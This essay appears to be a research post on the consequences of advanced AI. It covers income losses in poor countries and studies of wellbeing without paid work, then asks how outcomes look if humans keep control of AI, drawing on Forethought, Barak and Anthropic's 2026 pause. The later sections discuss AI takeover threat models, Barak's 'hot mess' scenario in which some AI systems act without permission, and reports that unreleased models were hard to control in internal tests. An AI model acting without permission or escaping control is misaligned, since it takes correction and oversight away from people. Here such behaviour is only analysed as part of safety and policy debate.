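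The rich countries could make up the whole loss with about 4% of their new income. But the main donor governments gave about 0.33% of national income in foreign aid in 2024, so this would take roughly 12 times as large a share. The people who lost out would also have no vote in the countries that had to pay.

Some poor countries could sell oil or minerals instead of labour. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their energy. But few countries could support themselves this way while natural resources earn so little of the world's income. Foreigners also often own the resources, including about half of those in South Africa.

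The outcome for other countries depends partly on who gets the profits from AI. Imas contrasts electricity, where most of the gains went to the people and firms that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the money. If freely available models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, businesses in Nigeria could use almost the same AI as businesses in California. The Nigerian businesses would still need robots, power, and something to sell in exchange for imports.

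Trammell advises these countries to buy shares in the world's companies soon, through a national fund or by helping citizens invest, and to train workers in case advanced AI takes longer to arrive. A country with an income of $2,000 per person might invest $100 per person each year for ten years. At a 20% annual return, the investments would then be worth about $2,600 per person and provide about $520 a year, roughly a quarter of current income. At 5%, they would provide only about $63 a year. Either result would depend on foreign governments letting the country keep its shares.

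## Whether people fare well without paid work

A public fund or a tax on capital could replace a worker's wages, but not the colleagues, routine or respect that came with the job. If the payments were generous and secure, people might hardly miss their jobs, or they might miss them so much that the money would not make up for the loss. No society has ever been in this position, so the evidence comes from people who are partly in it, such as pensioners and lottery winners.

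### What a job supplies besides money

In the Austrian village of Marienthal, most people lost their jobs when the textile factory closed during the Great Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues, who studied the village in the early 1930s, found that the villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed fewer library books, for example, even though the library no longer charged a fee.

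Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides money: structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a purpose shared with others, status, and a push to be active. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) tested this by combining 106 studies. The table shows how much less of each thing unemployed and retired people had than people with jobs. The gaps are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The last column shows how strongly each thing predicts mental health when the others stay the same.

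| What a job supplies | Gap for the unemployed | Gap for the retired | Weight for mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | – | 0.20 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | no clear gap | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Multiplying each gap except the one in money by its weight and adding the results gives a predicted loss of mental health of about 0.3 standard deviations for the unemployed and 0.2 for the retired. This estimate is rough because poor mental health can also cause people to lose their jobs, and older people may see fewer friends for reasons unrelated to retirement.

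Most of the difference between unemployed people and pensioners comes from status. Pensioners don't have a job either, but people generally don't think they should. If unemployed people had as much status as pensioners, their predicted loss would also fall to about 0.2.

Students had only slightly less of the five things than workers, and homemakers did not clearly differ from workers. So people can apparently get most of these things without a wage. Paul and colleagues suspect this is partly because both groups are still connected to employment, since students are preparing for jobs and many homemakers are on leave from one. Those connections would disappear if there were no jobs.

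### Losing a job and retiring from one

Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than workers, but dissatisfied people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes German research that addresses this by following the same people over time. Their satisfaction fell when they became unemployed, even if they lost their jobs because their company closed.

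Lost income explains part of the fall. *Job Loss or Income Loss*, a study of men, found that feeling short of money mattered more than the measured loss of income. A guaranteed income might therefore help more than its size suggests, because it would also remove the worry about money. But among immigrant men, much of the harm from job loss remained even after the researchers accounted for money.

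The harm from unemployment can last for years. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* followed 355 East Germans who were 23 in 1996, by which time half of them had been unemployed. By 2016 only 2% were unemployed, but those who had ever been out of work were still less satisfied with their lives than those who had not. Some of that gap may have existed before they lost their jobs.

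Results for retirement are much more mixed. Of the 19 studies in the review *Paradox of life after work*, nine linked retirement to lower life satisfaction, six linked it to higher, and four found no clear link. Choice seems to matter, since *The Impact of Retirement on Happiness and Loneliness in Poland* cites evidence that people pushed into retirement fare worse than those who choose it.

Pensioners and the unemployed are both imperfect guides to how people would fare without paid work. Most pensioners have already had a career and feel they have earned their rest, while the unemployed live among people who expect them to work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they officially retired. They had no job before or after, so their daily lives can't have changed much, but they no longer counted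 as unemployed.

This is good evidence that much of the harm comes from the expectation that adults should work. If nobody needed a job, that expectation would probably fade, but perhaps not quickly. In Marienthal, joblessness was normal and people became apathetic anyway, though they were also very poor and saw the factory's closure as a disaster.

### Extra money for people who can still work

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared players who had the same chances but won different amounts, so the differences in winnings were due only to luck. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large and too small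 to distinguish from zero.

These effects look tiny partly because $100,000 provides only about $6,000 a year over 20 years. If life satisfaction rises in proportion to the logarithm of income, the same data imply that doubling someone's income raises it by about 0.26 standard deviations.

Most lottery winners kept working and cut their hours only modestly, so their experience is evidence of how much money benefits people who can keep their jobs, but gives little evidence about life without a job. Winners also became richer than their neighbours, which would not happen if AI made everyone richer together.

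In the United States, the OpenResearch trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the larger payments reduced labour force participation by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. People spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers found no increase in childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Those who received the larger payments reported greater wellbeing than the others in the first year, but not in the second or third.

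These results don't rule out that a guaranteed income could make people happier for long. The payments raised the average household's income by about 40%, which was rarely enough to live on, and everyone knew that they would end. People can't organise their lives around not having a job if they will need one again in two years.

### Work compared with the same money

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated the effects of work from those of pay. It involved 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where refugees may not legally hold jobs. One group was paid to walk around the camp and record what their neighbours were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. A second group received the same money without working, and a third received only a small fee for answering surveys.

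After two months, the job had raised an index of wellbeing, which included depression, stress and self-worth, by 0.21 units, where a unit is roughly a standard deviation. The money alone had raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When offered another week of work without pay, 69% of the workers were willing to do it. About three quarters of those would do it even if they had to give up an easier activity that paid $2.50.

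The refugees had few alternatives to paid work. They typically spent eight waking hours a day on activities such as napping or sitting idle, and 78% showed signs of depression before the experiment. A retired teacher with a garden, a car and a choir has much better substitutes for a job.

Hussam and colleagues found little sign that company or a sense of helping the community explained the benefit. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. This would make it harder for voluntary work to provide the same benefit after full automation. If a family's income is secure whatever its members do, they can't feel valuable by earning it and would have to be needed for something else.

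From 2020 to 2024, the Austrian employment service also ran a trial in Marienthal itself, guaranteeing a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the municipality that includes the old factory settlement. Participants' work included renovating furniture, tending public gardens and helping elderly neighbours. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly assigned 31 of the first 62 participants to start about four months before the others.

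On a scale from 0 to 1, the early starters scored 0.68 for Jahoda's benefits, including money, compared with 0.57 for those still waiting. For general wellbeing, they scored 0.73 compared with 0.58. Starting early had no clear effect on anxiety, depression or social status. Participation was voluntary, and nobody who was offered a job after the training turned it down.

The trial does not isolate the value of work, because participants' income also rose by about €390 a month. Only about 43 people answered the relevant survey questions, so the estimates are imprecise. In both experiments people did work that somebody had to do, so neither shows whether they would value a job they knew a machine could do better.

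### Keynes on leisure and Bostrom on purpose

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times as well off and would have largely solved the problem of making a living. Their "permanent problem" would then be how to use their freedom well. He thought that for a long time most people would still need some work to be content, and suggested sharing the remaining work through three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

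There is some evidence that a small amount of work provides much of the benefit. The refugees' job took less than eight hours a week. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020), a survey of 558 people in Hawaii, found that fully retired people had a weaker sense of purpose than those still working, while partly retired people did not. This doesn't prove that part-time work preserves a sense of purpose, because people who lack purpose may be more likely to retire fully.

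Aristocrats, children and pensioners, who are often cited in reply to such worries, show that a good life doesn't require a salary. But aristocrats often had estates to run and a status that not everyone can have, because it depended on other people being below them. Children have schools and parents to organise their days. Keynes thought that most of the idle rich of his time had failed badly at living well, especially those without duties or ties, though he expected later generations to do better.

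Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which people lose the practical reasons for unpaid activities as well as for paid work. A pensioner today still cooks because otherwise there would be no dinner, and exercises because otherwise she would become weak. In a solved world, a machine would cook better than she does and a drug would keep her fit without effort. She could still cook and exercise, but she wouldn't need to. Even raising children might go better if parents left more of it to machines.

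He replies that technology could make people's lives far more enjoyable and their experiences much richer. People could also do things for their own sake, or set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. He adds that some goals would still require a particular person. If a woman wants her brother to speak at her wedding, a machine could not meet that goal by giving a better speech.

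Whether people can have purpose without paid work depends on what purpose means. Games and friendships can provide it if it means feeling absorbed in something worthwhile. But if purpose requires that something important would go wrong without one's effort, people would have very little of it in a world where AI could do all the necessary work, however happy they were. Human control would preserve some purpose of this second kind, because people would still have to decide what AI should do. If only a few hundred people made those decisions, though, everyone else would lose that purpose too.

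### How large a loss would cancel the gain

The Swedish lottery study provides a rough exchange rate between money and the other things a job supplies. If life without work lowers wellbeing by L standard deviations, income must be multiplied by

e^(L/b)

to make up for it. Here b is how much wellbeing rises for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. Lindqvist and colleagues' estimates imply that b is 0.38 for life satisfaction and 0.17 for happiness, though the second figure is very uncertain.

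| Loss from not working (L) | Income multiple needed, life satisfaction | Income multiple needed, happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (job minus equal cash, refugee experiment) | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 (predicted for the retired, without money) | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 (predicted for the unemployed, without money) | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 (a severe case) | 3.7 | 19 |

A tenfold rise in income would offset a loss of almost 0.9 standard deviations of life satisfaction, or about 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That is nearly three times the predicted loss for the unemployed. For happiness, it would offset a loss of only about 0.4.

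The table probably makes compensation look too easy. Its first three losses are mostly about mental health, on which lottery winnings had no clear effect, so perhaps no amount of money can make up for depression. Few prizes came close to multiplying income by ten, and money may offset less of a loss at such high incomes. But the table also leaves out longer and healthier lives, which could be worth more than the money to people who are already comfortable.

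On these figures, a cleaner whose income triples would probably be better off, especially if the job was exhausting and brought little respect. A surgeon who receives the same payment might lose both income and a vocation, and better health would then be the only material gain. Anyone whose payment only matches their old wage is in a similar position, unless they disliked their job.

Timing may matter as much as income. People who lose their jobs while most of their neighbours still work would bear the full stigma of unemployment, and the East German study suggests that the effects could last for decades. Their grandchildren might never expect to have a job, so they would miss having one much less.

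## Whether control can be assumed without changing everything else

People might keep control of advanced AI because it develops slowly, because its builders are careful, or because a few people restrict access to the best systems. These routes lead to very different societies, so assuming that humans stay in control also means assuming something about the kind of society they live in.

### An example with invented figures

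Suppose AI progress could be slow, fast with many people and companies able to use the best AI, or fast with a small central authority keeping the best AI to itself. The inputs in the table are all invented. They include a prior probability for each world, meaning its probability before we know whether humans keep control, and a value for each world if humans do keep control, on a scale where today's world scores 0.

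| World | Prior probability | Chance that humans keep control | Probability given control | Value given control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 40% | 98% | 47% | 2 |
| Fast progress, wide access | 40% | 70% | 33% | 10 |
| Fast progress, tight central control | 20% | 85% | 20% | −5 |

The total chance that humans keep control is

0.4 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.85 ≈ 0.84

Dividing each of the three products by this total gives the probabilities in the fourth column. Slow progress becomes more likely, and fast progress with wide access becomes less likely because people lose control most often in that case.

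With the prior probabilities, the expected value is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3.8. With the new probabilities, it falls to about 3.2, because the best world in this example is also the most dangerous. If we swapped the chances of control in the slow world and the wide-access world, the expected value would instead rise to 4.3.

### Learning that people kept control and causing them to keep it

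Both 3.8 and 3.2 can be correct, because they are answers to different questions. Suppose a time traveller reports only that humans still have the final say in 2100. This is evidence that progress was slow, so we should expect a value of 3.2. Suppose instead that an engineer invents a free device that makes every AI system obey and changes nothing else. All three worlds then keep their prior probabilities, and the expected value is 3.8.

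The difference comes from the worlds where humans would have lost control without the device. About 76% of these worlds have fast progress and wide access, 19% have tight central control, and 5% have slow progress. Their average value is 6.7, about twice that of the worlds where humans would have kept control anyway.

MacAskill expects the opposite, because a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run in other ways too. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would reach 19% of the best feasible value if it survived, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and would reach only 1%. Without knowing which world we are in, we should expect 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world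 has a 95% chance of being the badly run one, and the expected share falls to 1.9%.

Merely learning that the world survived has the opposite effect. It makes the well-run world more likely and raises the expected share from 10% to about 12%. This also affects MacAskill's model, which multiplies Surviving by Flourishing. Multiplying the averages of 80% and 10% gives 8%, but the expected value across these two worlds is about 9.6%, because the well-run world is more likely to survive. Removing all risk would therefore add only 0.4 percentage points, rather than the 2 points implied by multiplying the averages.

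Rescued worlds do badly in one example and well in the other because the danger has different causes. Carelessness makes a world more dangerous and worse to live in, whereas wide access to AI might make it more dangerous but better. Forethought gives another possible exception, in which very capable AI needs surprisingly little computing power. Faster progress then makes takeover more likely, but people who keep control can also achieve more with the computers they have. MacAskill and Trammell consider this weaker than their main argument, though they call the matter debatable.

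Trammell had already made the general point in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) that the kind of world we save depends on the catastrophe we prevent. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful civilisation as a violent one, so deflecting it saves an average world. A violent civilisation is more likely to start a nuclear war deliberately, so preventing such a war is more likely to save a violent world. AI takeover seems to fall somewhere between the two. If alignment is just a very hard technical problem, even a careful society could fail at it. If companies lose control because they are racing each other, that is stronger evidence that their society is badly run.

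One commenter on Trammell's post pointed out that people behave differently in different situations, so a leader's willingness to start a war is weak evidence about how people will behave in the long term. Another suggested that a successful rescue is itself evidence that people will restrain dangerous actors in future.

MacAskill's argument is a good reason not to assume that rescued worlds are average, but the fivefold drop depends on a very large gap in risk. If the risks were 15% and 25% instead of 2% and 38%, rescued worlds would reach 7.75% of the best feasible value, a drop of less than a quarter from the original 10%.

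### Restricting AI or distributing it

Measures to keep humans in control of AI also change who holds power. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak contrasts measures that restrict AI with measures that distribute it. Restrictions are meant to prevent misuse or loss of control, and include reserving the best models for governments and trusted organisations, keeping research secret or limiting open-source models. Wide access and more openness about how governments and AI companies use AI are meant to prevent power from becoming concentrated. A measure that reduces one of these dangers can therefore increase another.

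Suppose governments in the invented example put all fast AI development under tight central control. The chance that humans keep control rises from 84% to 90%, but the expected value if they do falls from 3.2 to about −2, which is worse than today. This result depends heavily on scoring tight central control at −5. An authority that answered to voters and shared the benefits might deserve a much higher score.

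Barak accepts some restrictions but wants them to target specific, measurable risks. He thinks companies can release powerful models safely if they monitor how people use them. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the worst outcome were a refusal, but would hesitate if the attempt could expose the whole plan. He also argues that if an AI system is reliable enough to do national security work or train its successor, its developers should be able to make it safe enough for the public. Secret uses worry him more, because outsiders can't spot failures.

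This is a good argument against assuming that secrecy makes AI safe, but it doesn't show that wide release is safe. Barak acknowledges that a model with a billion users faces different attacks from one used only inside a laboratory. A single user who got help engineering a virus could do enormous damage. Barak works at OpenAI, which makes money by selling access to its models.

Slowing AI down doesn't require restricting who can use it. Barak warns that a pause could protect the leading companies from competition and that intrusive inspections could concentrate power. But he was pleasantly surprised by a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that combines a slowdown with complete openness about research and broad access to AI.

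It also matters who decides the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. Even if Amodei is sincere, a slowdown on terms that suit Anthropic could help it stay ahead. A legislature could set the terms instead, but it would need people who understood the technology and did not depend on the companies.

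### How precautions could contribute to a "hot mess"

Barak guesses that the most likely bad outcome is a "hot mess" of many combined problems. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his example, people blame AI for large job losses, and public opposition slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the American government panics and stops the general release of new models. The best AI is now available only to AI companies and national security agencies. Rumours spread about what it can do, and China begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and attacks first.

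Some AI systems act without permission in this story, but people make the important decisions, including the decision to attack. Assuming that humans stay in control therefore doesn't rule out the war, unless it kills everyone. The government's restriction is a reasonable response to a terrorist attack, but it also increases the secrecy and fear that lead to war.

Barak calls this a rough outline of one possibility, and a chain with so many steps is unlikely to happen exactly as he describes. He is guessing what form a bad outcome would take, but he still thinks AI will more likely than not be very good for humanity.

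### The price of keeping control

Precautions can slow a company's AI development and require it to reassign staff. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

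A six-week pause in pretraining is long for a company in this race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, but one morning's share price is weak evidence of how much a delay will set the company back.

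The six-week delay probably slowed AI progress by much less than six weeks, because research continues during the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which the group thinks is slightly too low. But Anthropic's main aim was to improve security and alignment, and the number of days gained doesn't measure whether it succeeded.

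Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a limit on AI systems improving themselves. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates how much each rule would delay two milestones:

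| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

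A slowdown also delays the benefits. If AI could prevent every death, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would lead to roughly 18 to 26 million avoidable deaths at the current death rate. The real figure would be much lower, but the losses from a delay of many years could still be enormous.

Safety can also require companies to give fewer people access to their models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can catch up. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released, and that staff have debated whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. According to the article's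 more than two dozen sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

If companies keep using these models themselves, they gain abilities that nobody else has. An unreleased version of Claude, for example, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Companies could share some of the benefits through products for science and business, but outsiders would still depend on them for access. Keeping the models internal also wouldn't guarantee control. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Barak argues much the same. The public could therefore lose access without becoming much safer.

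### When the conditional estimate is useful

A conditional estimate helps show what people disagree about. Amodei thinks careful development can make the risks very small without a full pause, while Lifland thinks much more time is necessary. They could still agree completely about how good life would be if humans kept control. Two other people might agree on the risk but expect different futures, because one imagines humans keeping control through slow progress and the other through a secret government project. Asking them how humans kept control would reveal these different assumptions.

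It also helps people choose what to work on, as long as they use the right estimate. For protecting democracy or sharing wealth, the right estimate is how good the future will be in worlds where humans keep control, since that is where the work will matter. For preventing AI takeover, it is how good the future would be in worlds that the work would save from takeover. These estimates are 3.2 and 6.7 in the invented example, but 12% and 1.9% with Forethought's figures, which would give people less reason to focus on takeover.

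The conditional estimate is misleading when people are deciding whether to build advanced AI, because they can't count on keeping control. Suppose a slowdown turned half of the fast, wide-access worlds in the invented example into slow ones. It would lower the expected value given control from 3.2 to 1.9, but raise the chance of control from 84% to 90%. The slowdown would look like a mistake if judged only by the conditional estimate, but it would be worthwhile if losing control scored below about −18, which it easily could if it meant extinction.

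Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He doubts that Anthropic's standards are nearly high enough. Cures for most diseases would be wonderful, but their value can't settle whether the risk can be reduced that far.

Whether to build advanced AI also depends on what others will do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that expects an 80% chance of success if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the rival will go ahead anyway, stopping alone would make success less likely. But if an agreement to slow everyone down could raise the chance to 95%, the company should prefer that agreement to winning the race, unless the delay would do too much harm.
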